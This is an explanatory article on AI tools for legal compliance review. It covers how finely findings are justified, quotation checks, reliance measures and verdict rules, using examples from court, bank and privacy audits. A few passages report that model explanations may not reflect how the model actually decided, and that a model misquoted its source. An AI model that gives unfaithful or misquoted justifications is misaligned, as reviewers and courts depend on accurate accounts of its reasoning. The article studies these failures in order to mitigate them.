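# How finely AI compliance-review tools should justify their findings

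## Compliance review with AI, and the levels at which a finding can be justified

Compliance review means checking a document against a set of rules it must meet. A bank employee may review a loan file, a company lawyer a supplier's contract, and a court attorney a creditor's filings. For each rule, or requirement, the reviewer finds the relevant passages, decides whether the document meets it, and records the reasons in case someone later asks for them. Many requirements consist of smaller conditions, called sub-requirements, all of which must hold.

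Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do a first pass of a compliance review. The tool processes the document and returns a finding on a requirement, such as "satisfied" or "not satisfied", usually with some justification. A person then checks the finding and makes the decision. How much the tool helps that person depends partly on how finely it divides its results. If it gives a single verdict on a long file, the reviewer still has to do most of the searching, but a separate finding on every sentence could take longer to read than the file itself.

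### Where the tools enter the work

The usual reason for wanting an AI compliance-review tool is a shortage of time, and the Superior Court of Los Angeles County is an extreme case. Its staff receive as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt-collection cases each year. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant does not respond, and only 6% of defendants in these cases do. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) estimates that the court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, in which they must verify more than a dozen statutory requirements. The files in the study's sample averaged about 55 pages, and the researchers' own assistants, working from written guidelines, needed 14.1 minutes for each.

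The team also audited 188 cases in which the court had already granted judgment. It found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the plaintiff should have corrected first. Because the defendant is absent, there is usually no opposing party to catch what the reviewer misses. The researchers worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build an LLM tool, the Default Assistant, that gives a recommendation on each requirement and leaves the decision to the court.

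Privacy notices, in which companies explain what they do with personal data, are another common subject. *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026), one of several recent comparisons of human and machine checks in this area, covers shopping sites that fall under Saudi Arabia's data-protection law. The LLM was more accurate than the human analysts in some cases, particularly where the right passage was hard to find because a policy was overly long or lacked useful headings.

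The search problem is even more acute in contract review. Atri (2026), in *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval*, trained a small model to score pairs of rules and contract clauses. Only about 0.6% of the pairs in the compliance dataset had a positive label, so almost every clause is irrelevant to a given rule. The model sorts the pairs into three bands (compliant, non-compliant and "needs human review") because, in Atri's view, a bare yes or no leads people either to trust a tool too much or to ignore it.

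Recording reasons matters in all these settings. Atri points out that in regulated industries an audit finding must trace back to specific clauses, and reviewers must explain both what they decided and why. A lawyer writing on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, makes a related point about businesses that may later have to justify an AI-driven compliance decision to a regulator. *Can AI reduce the work it creates*, an article in the Daily Journal, a legal publication, applies the same standard to courts, where a judge should be able to see what the system reviewed, which rule it applied, and why it did or did not flag an issue.

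AI is already widely used, although the surveys measure its use loosely. White & Case's *2025 Global compliance risk benchmarking survey* (2025) covered 265 senior compliance, legal and risk professionals. Of these, 36% reported using AI in both compliance and investigations and another 26% in compliance only, a total of 62%. Among the users, 85% applied it to reviewing documents during investigations. Neither figure isolates the checking of a document against a list of requirements, so the share of respondents who use AI for that could be well below 62%. In the Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), which covers a broader population, 40% of 1,514 respondents said that their organisations used generative AI, up from 22% a year earlier. The institute drew that sample from Thomson Reuters' own lists and screened out people unfamiliar with AI, which probably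 raises the figure.

### A privacy notice and twelve requirements

Take an imaginary online bookshop, Fernhill Books, with a six-page privacy notice. A reviewer has to check the notice against Article 13 of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection regulation, which sets out what a company must tell people when it collects data from them. In shortened form the article contains twelve requirements, some of which apply only in certain circumstances:

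1. the company's identity and contact details
2. contact details of its data protection officer
3. the purposes of the processing and its legal basis
4. the legitimate interests on which the company relies
5. the recipients of the data
6. transfers of the data outside the EU
7. how long the company keeps the data, or the criteria for deciding this
8. the customer's rights, such as access, correction and erasure
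9. the right to withdraw consent
10. the right to complain to a supervisory authority
11. whether the customer has to provide the data, and what follows from refusing
12. any automated decision-making

The list of requirements a tool checks already affects the result. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) describes two older tools that check privacy policies under the GDPR. AutoCompliance covers Article 13, while PolicyChecker also covers Article 14, which concerns data that a company obtains from third parties. The same notice could therefore pass AutoCompliance's check and fail PolicyChecker's.

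Fernhill's notice meets eleven of the twelve requirements. It fails requirement 7 because of section 6, on page 4, which reads: "We delete order records after six years. We keep browsing data for as long as we need it." The first sentence is fine, but the second gives no retention period, and the reviewer does not accept "as long as we need it" as a criterion. A tool could report this defect in four ways.

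| Level | What the tool reports | What the reviewer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Document | "Non-compliant." | Find out which of the twelve requirements failed, and where |
| Requirement | "Requirement 7, retention period: not satisfied." | Find the retention terms and work out what is missing |
| Claim | "The notice contains no period or criterion for keeping browsing data." | Check this one statement against the notice |
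| Passage | Section 6, page 4: "We keep browsing data for as long as we need it." | Read the sentence and judge whether it meets requirement 7 |

The granularity of the tool's output is the size of the unit that gets its own justification. The document-level verdict, at the top of the table, is one result for the whole notice. It can also be a score, but a score as high as 92% (eleven out of twelve) would hide the retention problem. To combine separate findings into this verdict, a tool needs an aggregation rule, for instance that one failed requirement fails the document. A claim, in the third row, is a single statement that a reviewer can check on its own.

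Each step down narrows the search but adds more items to check. Twelve findings on Fernhill's notice could become thirty or forty claims, most of them about terms that have nothing wrong with them. The narrowest view can also mislead. Suppose page 5 of the notice had a cookie table with the entry "browsing data: 13 months". A reviewer who read only the passage from page 4 would confirm a false flag, a finding that reports a defect where there is none.

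### How fine the unit is, and what supports it

The last row of the table changes two things at once. It shrinks the unit to a passage, and it also puts the notice's own words in front of the reviewer. These are separate choices. Granularity is about how much of the document, or of the list of requirements, one finding covers. The other choice is what the tool offers in support of the finding. That can be quoted evidence, meaning a passage or table copied from the document and shown with its location, or a written explanation, meaning prose by the model that argues for the finding. Either one counts as a justification, and a tool may supply both. Fernhill's defect can appear in any combination:

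| | Written explanation only | Quoted evidence only |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the document | "Non-compliant, because the notice is vague about how long the company keeps personal data." | "Non-compliant", followed by the sentence from section 6, page 4 |
| One finding per requirement | "Requirement 7: not satisfied, because the retention terms are too open-ended for a customer to rely on." | "Requirement 7: not satisfied", followed by the same sentence and its location |

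The lower left cell calls for the most caution, because a tool could produce twelve paragraphs of this kind, one for each requirement, that look thorough but don't show the reviewer a single line of the notice. The reviewer could test them only by repeating the search. Fine granularity alone therefore does little to make a finding checkable. The upper right cell has the opposite weakness, since the reviewer can check the quoted sentence at once but learns nothing about the other eleven requirements.

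Existing tools combine the two choices differently. The Default Assistant works at the level of sub-requirements and supplies both kinds of support. One sub-requirement in a debt case is that the complaint must allege the date of the defendant's last payment. Worledge and colleagues reproduce an example in which the screen shows the recommendation "Satisfied", a one-sentence explanation that gives the date, and the sentence from the complaint containing the date, with its page number. The reviewer then marks the sub-requirement as satisfied or not.

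*Beyond GDPR* (2026), which applies US state privacy laws to the policies of augmented-reality apps, describes a tool that supports its findings differently depending on the requirement. For requirements about which data an app collects and why, an LLM checks one passage against one requirement at a time and must return exact quotes, to preserve the original wording for legal interpretation. For others, such as the notice of users' rights, the tool checks only whether an earlier stage has labelled a passage as covering that subject. This simpler check makes sense where the requirement is only that a disclosure exist. It would not have caught Fernhill's defect, because the notice does have a passage on retention and the fault is in its wording.

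### Over-reliance and under-reliance

The reviewer has to accept or reject whatever the tool displays, and can err by accepting output that is wrong (over-reliance) or rejecting output that is right (under-reliance). One source of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to give automated output more weight than the evidence for it warrants. Many compliance staff are concerned about over-reliance on AI, including 55% of respondents from publicly listed companies and 35% of those from private ones in White & Case's survey.

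Suppose that a tool checks a batch of privacy notices and produces 100 findings, of which 20 are wrong. The reviewer's decisions come out like this:

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's finding is wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Tool's finding is right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The over-reliance rate is 8 out of 20, or 40%, and the under-reliance rate is 4 out of 80, or 5%. The gap looks wider than it is because the two percentages have different denominators. The reviewer accepted eight wrong findings and rejected four correct ones. Each finding is either "satisfied" or "not satisfied", so rejecting a wrong one gives the right answer. The reviewer therefore ends with 88 correct decisions, eight more than the tool alone, despite the 40% over-reliance rate.

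Calculating these rates requires knowing which findings are wrong. Worledge and colleagues had three trained assistants label every case independently and took the majority view. Before the majority vote, agreement between the annotators on five of the seven requirements ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Some of the findings that such a study counts as a tool's errors will therefore be ones on which careful people disagree. The justification can also be wrong when the finding is right, as when a tool correctly finds that requirement 7 is not met but quotes the sentence about order records. The simple rates don't measure this, but Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, mention an extension of the usual measures that tracks the correctness of explanations separately.

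Researchers do not agree on how to measure reliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance. Eight of the 22 used the agreement fraction, which is the share of all advice that people accept. In the table above, that share is 84%. A second reviewer who accepted all 80 correct findings and four of the wrong ones would also score 84%, but with half the over-reliance and no under-reliance.

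Another approach compares assisted reviewers with unaided ones. Worledge and colleagues count a case as over-reliance only if the assisted reviewer accepted a wrong recommendation and an unaided reviewer got the same requirement right. This excludes mistakes that people would have made anyway. If unaided reviewers had judged five of the eight items in the table correctly, the count would fall from eight to five, and the rate from 40% to 25%, with no change in the assisted reviewer's decisions.

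In 20 of the 22 experiments, people answered on their own before seeing the advice, and could then revise their answer. This lets researchers calculate how often people switch, and separate those who started out wrong and received good advice from those who started out right and received bad advice. The Default Assistant shows its recommendation from the start, so there is no first answer to compare. Results from the two-step experiments therefore apply only roughly to such a tool, especially since 20 of the 22 studies recruited novices.

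Other measures suit other kinds of output. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the "weight of advice", which measures on a continuous scale how far a person's answer moves towards the advice. It works for an estimate of damages, but hardly for a choice between "satisfied" and "not satisfied". When the tool drafts text, researchers can count how much of it the reviewer edits. But they cannot tell from the amount of editing alone whether the reviewer trusted a lightly edited draft too much or the draft needed little editing.

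## How a tool produces a justified finding for each requirement

The Default Assistant, the Stanford tool for the Los Angeles court, goes through five steps to produce a finding:

1. People split the law into requirements and sub-requirements. They do this once, before the tool processes any case.
2. For each sub-requirement, the tool retrieves the pages of the case file that are most likely to bear on it.
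3. A language model extracts candidate quotations and tables from those pages.
4. Ordinary software looks for each candidate in the original file and discards any that it cannot find.
5. The language model receives the remaining quotations and writes the finding, with an explanation that cites them.

An error in an early step carries through to the end, often with no visible sign. If step 2 misses a page, step 5 cannot recover it, and the explanation will read as smoothly as any other.

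### Splitting the rules

One requirement in a debt case concerns the defendant's last payment and has three parts: the complaint must allege the date, evidence in a sworn declaration must support it, and the plaintiff must have filed the complaint within four years of that date. The last check needs the date from the earlier ones, so the Default Assistant runs each check after those it depends on and passes information forward. This avoids a second search for the date, but misreading it in one check can also make the next one wrong.

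Legal experts and court staff wrote the Default Assistant's list of requirements, but a language model can also produce such a list. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype at Erste Bank, an Austrian bank, that starts from a lending policy of 90 numbered paragraphs. The model first keeps only the paragraphs that contain a concrete requirement about the content of a loan application, which excludes definitions and rules about who may approve a loan. For each remaining paragraph, it then checks a sample application and discards the paragraph if the application lacks the kind of information that the requirement concerns.

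Voboril ran this extraction five times. Each run produced 34 to 36 rules, and 33 of the 37 distinct rules appeared in every run. The final list has the 36 rules that appeared in at least three runs. This consistency is good, but it would not reveal a requirement that the model drops every time. Better evidence is that all 16 rules a bank expert had marked as critical appeared in all five runs. The model could also discard a rule during the check against sample applications if the samples share an omission that breaks it. People can inspect and correct the list before the bank uses it, which is one reason for keeping extraction separate from checking.

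A requirement can also remain too coarse. *CTRAG* (Roman, Rafferty and Devereux, 2026) describes a tool that checks company documents against 240 controls, each phrased as a question. The sample control asks whether the company's procedures for security incidents assign roles to staff. Under the control's guidelines, the analyst also confirms that the documents set out each person's responsibilities and that the company has reviewed the policy within the past 12 months. A single "Pass" or "Fail" covers all these conditions, so a reviewer who sees "Fail" does not know which one the company missed.

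Splitting the rules into requirements, however finely, commits the tool to one interpretation of them. Several judges at the Los Angeles court are considering a stricter reading of the hearsay requirements. Worledge and colleagues designed their tool so that developers can edit one requirement with little effect on the others, but they acknowledge that putting legal knowledge into software makes that knowledge harder to change.

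### Finding the right pages

Many court filings are scanned images, so the Default Assistant first converts them to text with an optical character recognition service that preserves the layout of tables. It then divides the text at page boundaries, which keeps tables and headings together. For each page it stores an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text. Each sub-requirement has its own search query, and the tool retrieves the four or ten pages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. In an average file of 55 pages, the model receives 7% to 18% of the pages. Worledge and colleagues report that retrieval rarely failed on the 20 cases they used for development, but give no retrieval figure for the 168 evaluation cases.

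A tool can quote a document accurately, reason correctly from the quote, and still reach a wrong finding because it missed a page. For example, if it retrieved page 4 of Fernhill's notice but missed the hypothetical cookie table on page 5, it would wrongly flag the notice based on a real sentence from page 4.

Retrieval also depends on the size of the pieces. Roman and colleagues divide documents into sentences, paragraphs or groups of logically connected sentences. A single sentence may answer a direct question, but a more complex question needs the surrounding text. In a deployment at a large professional services firm, their tool found 85% of the relevant cases (its recall) and had an F1 score of 78%. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of positive results that are correct, so these figures imply a precision of about 72%. If "positive" here means a failed control, as the emphasis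 on missed non-compliance suggests, the tool missed about one failure in seven, and more than a quarter of its flags were false.

The loan-policy checker does not use retrieval. It gives the model the whole application with one rule at a time, so no page is left out, though the model can still misread a page. One application lacked the required covenants (conditions the borrower must meet, such as certain financial ratios) but ended with a list of covenants from a previous loan. The model could not tell which loan the listed covenants belonged to, and the tool did not report that the required ones were missing.

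This approach becomes expensive for very large collections. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (Möller, 2026) describes an audit of 56,198 web pages from 84 insurers' sites. Screening rules and a cheaper language model selected 18,215 pages for in-depth review and gave the other 37,983 lower priority. Möller then had another model check 300 of the lower-priority pages, oversampling groups where problems seemed likely, and it flagged 100 of them as possibly needing review. These results show that a page cannot count as a pass just because it has no finding, but they don't show how many problems the audit missed overall, because the sample was not random and no person checked the results.

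### Checking that the quotations exist

A language model asked to quote a passage may change a few words or invent the passage entirely. The Default Assistant therefore searches the case file for each quotation, using fuzzy matching that ignores differences in spacing and tolerates small differences in wording. It finds tables by searching for the values in them. When it finds a match, it replaces the model's version with text copied directly from the file. If it finds no match, it drops the quotation before writing the finding. It therefore also drops genuine quotations when the matching fails, for instance because the scan was poor.

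*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) checks AI-written summaries and answers against the source texts without having the model copy passages. The method would also suit a contract. The tool numbers every sentence in the source, and the model returns the numbers of the sentences it selects, along with a summary of what they say. Software discards any number that does not exist and looks up the text of the rest. This prevents the model from making up a source sentence, though it may still choose an irrelevant one.

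The health-insurer audit is more lenient. Its "minimum evidence checks" remove records that lack traceable evidence and downgrade those with incomplete legal or source support. Of the 35,998 records that remained after these checks, the software had located the quoted passage on the page for 31,347 (87%). It had not located the passage for 4,631, and another 20 had no quotation status. Both groups stayed in the workload on the condition that someone check the evidence before any public use. The exact rules are proprietary, so an outsider cannot tell why one unlocated quotation leads to removal and another does not. The share of located quotations varied by subject, from 92% for legal framing to 68% for contradictions. A contradiction often involves two passages, or a passage and an outside source, which may be hard to capture in one quotation.

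Checks of this kind often catch correct conclusions with missing or invalid citations. In *GANDR*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six systems on 185 legal questions. Each system had to cite passages by label, using only passages that the search had returned. With plain prompting, the model reached the right conclusion on 57.3% of the questions, according to an LLM judge. Counting only correct answers that also contained citations, all matching supplied passages, lowered the figure to 38.4%. The same requirement lowered the score of a system with separate "researcher" and "writer" models from 58.4% to 21.6%. Some of these failures were missing or badly formatted citations rather than invented ones, but a reader cannot follow those either. The researchers' own system, also called GANDR, fell only from 71.9% to 70.8%.

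None of these checks shows that a quotation supports the finding. Fernhill's sentence "We delete order records after six years" would pass all of them, even if the tool cited it as proof that the notice gives a retention period for browsing data. Möller likewise points out that finding a passage on the page confirms only that the words occur there.

A quotation can also lose its meaning outside its context. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a claim that John Smith was the CEO of a company, where the selected sentence begins "He served as its CEO". The sentence supports the claim only if "he" is Smith and "its" refers to that company. So when VeriTrail checks a claim against an original source, it gives the model the full passage around the selected sentence. The Default Assistant gives the model only the quotations and tables it has located, so the model is more likely to misread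 an ambiguous quotation. The reviewer can still open the original page.

### Why the explanation comes last

A model can also write an explanation and its citations together, or write the explanation first and look for sources afterwards. In the second case, the search starts from a conclusion the model has already reached, and a passage on the same topic can easily be mistaken for support. Suppose a model decides too quickly that Fernhill's notice meets requirement 7. The search would turn up the sentence about order records, and the tool would cite it as support for an incorrect finding.

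If the tool extracts evidence first, it can show the model both retention sentences before the model has a conclusion to justify. The explanation then starts from text known to be in the document. The finding may still be wrong, because the extraction step may pick only the favourable sentence.

Worledge and colleagues cite two earlier studies in support of this evidence-first order. Slobodkin and colleagues (2024) found that it led to fewer unsupported claims than writing the answer and citations together. A 2024 study by three of the Default Assistant's developers found that it gave more precise and more complete citations than existing systems, including one that added citations afterwards. Both results concern citation quality, and better citations may not lead to better compliance decisions. Without a human reviewer, the Default Assistant's findings matched the annotators' majority view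 in 87% to 98% of cases, depending on the requirement. In a trial, law students who used the tool were faster and more accurate than those who worked unaided. The researchers did not test a version that cited its sources afterwards, so neither result shows how much the evidence-first order contributed.

### Splitting an explanation into claims

A citation may support only part of an explanation. In GANDR, a model called the Critic splits the explanation into separate claims, pairs each with the passage it cites, and labels it as supported, partially supported, unsupported or miscited. The Critic receives the question, the passages and the finished draft, but not the reasoning behind it. But the Critic is a second copy of the model that wrote the draft, so it may miss the same errors.

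These labels are advice to the reader and rarely affect the answer. In 912 of 925 runs, GANDR accepted the first draft because it had the right structure and citation format, regardless of how the Critic judged its claims. Rewriting did not fix any of the other 13. Qian and colleagues therefore do not attribute any gain in accuracy to the claim-by-claim audit.

To test the labels, two annotators with legal training judged 148 claims without knowing how the tool had labelled them. They agreed on 131 claims (88.5%, kappa 0.846), and their labels for those claims became the reference. The tool's label matched the reference label on only 45.8% of these claims (kappa 0.275). "Miscited" was the least reliable label, correct for 15 of the 35 claims that received it.

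Much of the disagreement was about the type of defect. With only two categories, "supported" and "needs attention", 80% of the tool's flags were correct, and it caught 88% of the claims that needed attention. The published rates correspond to these counts:

| | Annotators: needs attention | Annotators: supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the claim | 77 | 19 | 96 |
| Tool passes the claim | 11 | 24 | 35 |
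| Total | 88 | 43 | 131 |

The second row matters most to a reviewer who plans to skip the claims the tool passed, since nearly a third of them needed attention. The 88% is probably too high for ordinary use. The researchers sampled equal numbers of claims with each of the four labels, so the tool had flagged three-quarters of the sample. If it passes a larger share of claims in everyday use, the defects it misses will make up a larger share of all defects. Both annotators were collaborators on the project.

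The annotators judged only the claims that the tool had extracted, so the test could not detect errors in the splitting. If the tool drops the second half of the explanation "The notice gives a retention period for order records but not for browsing data", the remaining claim is true and the audit finds no error, but nobody has checked the point that decides requirement 7. Splitting too far can also make a true claim false, as when "The notice gives no retention period for browsing data" loses its last three words.

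Even when splitting a claim preserves its meaning, the size of the pieces affects how well a model can verify them. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) gave several small language models claims with different numbers of facts, along with retrieved evidence. One model was most confident on claims with a single fact, another on claims with two, and a third on claims with four, so the finest split was not always the best. The exact sizes may not carry over to current systems, since the models were small and are now old.

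Lu and colleagues then trained a program to keep splitting claims until they reached the size that suited the verifier. Accuracy rose by an average of 12 percentage points on claims from the search engine Perplexity. The results were much weaker on ChatGPT's claims. For those with four facts, the new method gave higher confidence but lower accuracy than all four older splitting methods. A verifier's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether the pieces are the right size.

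Very small claims can also inflate a score, a problem that Lu and colleagues trace to earlier research. A tool might split a statement about Fernhill into four claims: the notice exists, it has a section on retention, the section mentions browsing data, and the section gives a period for keeping it. Three of the four are true, so the statement scores 75%, but the only claim that matters for the requirement is false. Metropolitansky and Larson reduce this risk by using the small claims only to help find evidence and then judging the original claim as a whole.

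### When no quotation can show the defect

A finding of "not satisfied" often rests on something the document leaves out. If Fernhill's notice did not mention the right to complain to a supervisory authority, no sentence in it would prove the omission. Qian and colleagues reproduce an example from a co-marketing agreement. Asked whether the agreement addressed the ownership of intellectual property, GANDR answered that it did not and cited a clause on revenue sharing. The Critic labelled the claim unsupported because the clause was about something else. The label is correct about the citation, but the claim could still be true, and no single clause could have proved it. The researchers describe such claims as an edge case that future versions of the labels should handle explicitly.

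To check a finding that evidence is missing, the reviewer needs to know where the tool searched. With the Default Assistant, "Not Satisfied" may mean that the file lacks the evidence, that the tool did not retrieve the right page, or that the software discarded a genuine quotation. VeriTrail's "Not Fully Supported" label is similarly ambiguous, because the tool uses it both when the source contradicts a claim and when the model selects no sentences as evidence. After a negative result on a set of intermediate summaries, VeriTrail guards against missed evidence by searching the material behind all of them, including those that yielded no evidence.

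The loan-policy checker has separate labels for some of these situations. Voboril ran its 36 rules on 11 real loan applications, which makes 396 checks:

| Label | Number of checks | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 290 | The application satisfies the rule, or the rule does not apply |
| Policy exception | 41 | The case falls under an exception that the bank may permit but must document |
| Non-compliant | 38 | The rule applies and the application does not satisfy it |
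| Missing information | 25 | The tool lacks the information it needs to decide |
| Manual review required | 2 | The rule calls for human judgement |

Most of the "missing information" labels came from rules that refer to documents the tool could not access. That label is more useful to a reviewer than a plain "non-compliant", which would suggest a fault in the application. The "compliant" label is less informative because it covers both rules that the application satisfies and rules that do not apply to it. To confirm a "compliant" result, a reviewer may have evidence to check if the application satisfies the rule, but only a precondition if the rule does not apply.

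The bank already knew of 13 policy exceptions in these applications, and the tool flagged 11 of them. One of the two it missed was the case of the old covenants. In the other, the model identified the exception but chose the label "compliant" because the application had already disclosed it. The tool also found defects that earlier reviewers had overlooked, such as missing collateral and a blank environmental and social risk section. It raised some false flags, but Voboril reviewed only selected findings with an expert, so there is no error rate for the 396 checks.

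Sometimes the missing fact is outside the document. A web page may accurately describe a rule that has since changed, and a language model trained before the change would not detect the error. Möller calls this "double blindness". The audit addresses this with a list of selected legal and medical updates that prompt a check against the current source.

### Whether the explanation reflects how the model decided

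An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually led the model to its answer. Worledge and colleagues cite research by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who showed that language models' explanations are not always faithful. Evidence-first writing limits this problem but does not solve it. The reviewer knows which quotations the model had available, but not how much weight it gave them or whether something it had learned in training determined its answer.

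This may not be a serious obstacle to checking a single finding. The statement "section 6 gives no period for browsing data" is true or false regardless of how the model arrived at it, and the reviewer can check it by reading section 6. The problem is more serious when someone uses the explanation to predict how the tool will behave on other documents, or accepts the reasoning without reading the source.

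In *Judging by the Rules*, Xu, Arodi and colleagues (2026) describe CALLM, a small language model they built with this limitation in mind. It checks company statements under Australia's Modern Slavery Act. CALLM receives one sentence from a statement, the surrounding text, and the key rules for one legal criterion. It returns "yes" or "no" with a rationale that goes through the rules. The researchers intend these rationales for an expert to verify and "not as explanations to be trusted on their own".

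During training, CALLM produced several answers to each example and received points for the correct format, the correct label and the quality of the rationale. A second model, the judge, scored the rationale for accuracy, clarity and fidelity to the rules, among other qualities. CALLM reached an average F1 of 0.639 over nine criteria, compared with 0.559 for the same model trained without the judge and 0.617 for GPT-4o, a much larger model. Rewarding good rationales therefore seems to have improved its answers too, although it still made many errors. In a blind comparison, five volunteers preferred CALLM's rationales to GPT-4o's in 200 of 270 judgements. Only two of the five knew the field, and the study did not test whether the rationales helped anyone catch a wrong answer.

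Because the judge scores only what CALLM writes, training can make the rationales look more like careful legal reasoning without making them more faithful. The judge can also miss plain errors. In an example that Xu and colleagues present as a success, the criterion was whether a company describes how it remedies cases of modern slavery. Rule 1 covers cases the company has declared, and Rule 2 covers hypothetical future ones. CALLM's answer was correct, but its rationale treats Rule 1 as covering future cases too, and the judge still gave it 0.9 out of 1.

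In a second example, CALLM incorrectly answered "yes" for a sentence reporting that "the boards of the three reporting entities" had approved a joint statement. The sentence did not satisfy the rules on joint approval, and CALLM's rationale misquoted it as referring to "the boards of each of the reporting entities". The judge lowered the score to 0.5 because of the gap in the legal reasoning, but its comments do not mention the altered quotation. The Default Assistant's matching step would probably have restored the original words, though the answer could still have been wrong.

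## How separate findings become one verdict on the document

Separate findings, however well justified, still have to be combined into one decision about the document. Fernhill Books has to either publish its notice or rewrite it, and a court has to either grant a judgment or refuse it. An aggregation rule determines that decision from the findings.

Some tools have no such rule and let the language model write the overall verdict, which can then contradict its reasons. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing chip-design code and found 15 responses in which a model gave a verdict and then reached the opposite conclusion in its explanation. When the models had to write their reasons first, all 15 verdicts were correct. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI customer-service agents in regulated industries, instead requires its LLM judge to fail a conversation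 if any one of its findings is a failure, however minor.

### Four common rules

Fernhill's notice fails one requirement out of twelve. The main aggregation rules report that differently:

| Rule | Result for Fernhill | What it keeps | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail if any requirement fails | "Non-compliant" | That something is wrong | How many requirements failed, and how badly |
| Weighted score | 92%, with equal weights | The rough extent of the problem | Whether the lost points concern something vital |
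| Severity classes | "One major defect", if retention counts as major | The seriousness of the worst failure | The combined effect of many minor ones |
| Middle band | "Needs human review", if the tool is unsure about requirement 7 | The tool's uncertainty | Errors that the tool makes confidently |

The first rule often matches the law, since a notice that omits one applicable item of Article 13 breaches the article. The Default Assistant applies the same rule one level down, where one failed sub-requirement fails its parent requirement. Under this rule, satisfied requirements cannot make up for a serious defect, but a notice with one vague sentence gets the same verdict as a blank page.

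A score separates those two cases. In *W-RAG* (2026), which covers AI-written business documents, an LLM judge labels each item on a checklist as fully, partially or not satisfied, and the labels then become numbers. The total depends on choices that are easy to overlook, such as how to count requirements that don't apply. The prompt in *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models* (2025) allows "not applicable" as an answer, alongside "yes", "no" and "unclear". Suppose three of Fernhill's twelve requirements don't apply and the notice meets eight of the other nine. If the tool counts the three as satisfied, the notice scores 11 out of 12, or 92%. If it leaves them out, the score is 8 out of 9, or 89%. With a pass mark of 90%, the notice passes only under the first method.

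Severity classes let a reviewer deal with the worst problems first, but someone has to assign the classes in advance, and a defect's seriousness can depend on the case. A vague retention period for browsing data matters more if a shop sells books about illnesses than if it sells cookbooks.

### What the strictest rule does to twelve findings

Suppose a tool checks a large batch of notices like Fernhill's and fails any notice with at least one flag. Each requirement fails in 5% of notices. The tool catches 90% of the failures and falsely flags 3% of the satisfied requirements. Assume for now that all these events are independent. The figures are invented, but they make the tool right on about 97% of its findings, near the top of the Default Assistant's range.

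- The share of notices with at least one defect is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.
- The share of fully compliant notices that the tool flags anyway is 1 − 0.97¹², or 31%.
- Correct flags make up 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 of all findings, and false flags make up 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0285. The share of flags that are right is therefore 0.045 / 0.0735, or 61%.

For 1,000 notices, the verdicts come out roughly like this:

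| | No real defect | At least one real defect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool passes the notice | 375 | 25 | 400 |
| Tool fails the notice | 165 | 435 | 600 |
| Total | 540 | 460 | 1,000 |

The tool gets 97% of its findings right but only 81% of its verdicts. A single flag fails a notice, even if that flag is wrong, so most of the wrong verdicts are false alarms. For the same reason, the tool passes 25 of the 460 defective notices.

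A more lenient rule fails fewer compliant notices but passes more defective ones. With equal weights and a pass mark of 90%, a notice fails only if it has two or more flags, which cuts the share of compliant notices that fail from 31% to 5%. However, 74% of the defective notices have exactly one defect, so they would pass even if every finding were correct.

The share of correct flags also depends heavily on how rare failures are. If each requirement failed in 1% of notices instead of 5%, only 23% of the same tool's flags would be right. *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026) reports similarly low figures for ten open models on ContractNLI, a test in which a model decides whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. When the models reported a contradiction, they were right only 12% to 29% of the time. Rarity is probably not the whole explanation, since they also found only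 13% to 56% of the real contradictions.

The strict rule becomes useless on very long lists. *SARA* (Hillebrand, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that auditors at PwC Germany use on corporate sustainability reports. The EU's reporting standards contain about 1,700 requirements, though only some apply to any given company. The shorter of the two checklists used in the test had 397. With a false-flag rate of 3%, a flawless report would get about 12 false flags on that list, and its chance of getting none would be about six in a million.

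SARA rates each requirement separately as fulfilled, partially fulfilled or not fulfilled. It splits the requirement into aspects and quotes the report's text for each, so a "partially fulfilled" verdict comes with an explanation of what is missing. If the auditor adds or removes a passage, the tool reassesses the requirement. Hillebrand and colleagues have tested how well SARA finds the relevant passages, but not yet whether its verdicts are right.

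### When errors come in clusters

Real errors are rarely independent. A bad scan can spoil several findings on the same document, and a badly worded requirement can produce the same false flag on one document after another. Either can change the number of false alarms a great deal while the average false-flag rate stays at 3% and the share of correct flags at 61%:

| How the false flags fall | Compliant notices with at least one false flag |
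|---|---|
| Every requirement in every notice has a 3% rate | 31% |
| 5% of notices are bad scans with a 41% rate, and the rest have a 1% rate | 16% |
| One requirement has a 36% rate, and the other eleven have none | 36% |

When bad scans cause the false flags, fewer notices are affected, but each badly scanned one gets about five. A reviewer who finds one such mistake therefore has reason to doubt the other flags on the same notice. If a single requirement causes all the false flags, correcting it removes them all, but a reviewer who sees one notice at a time may not spot the pattern.

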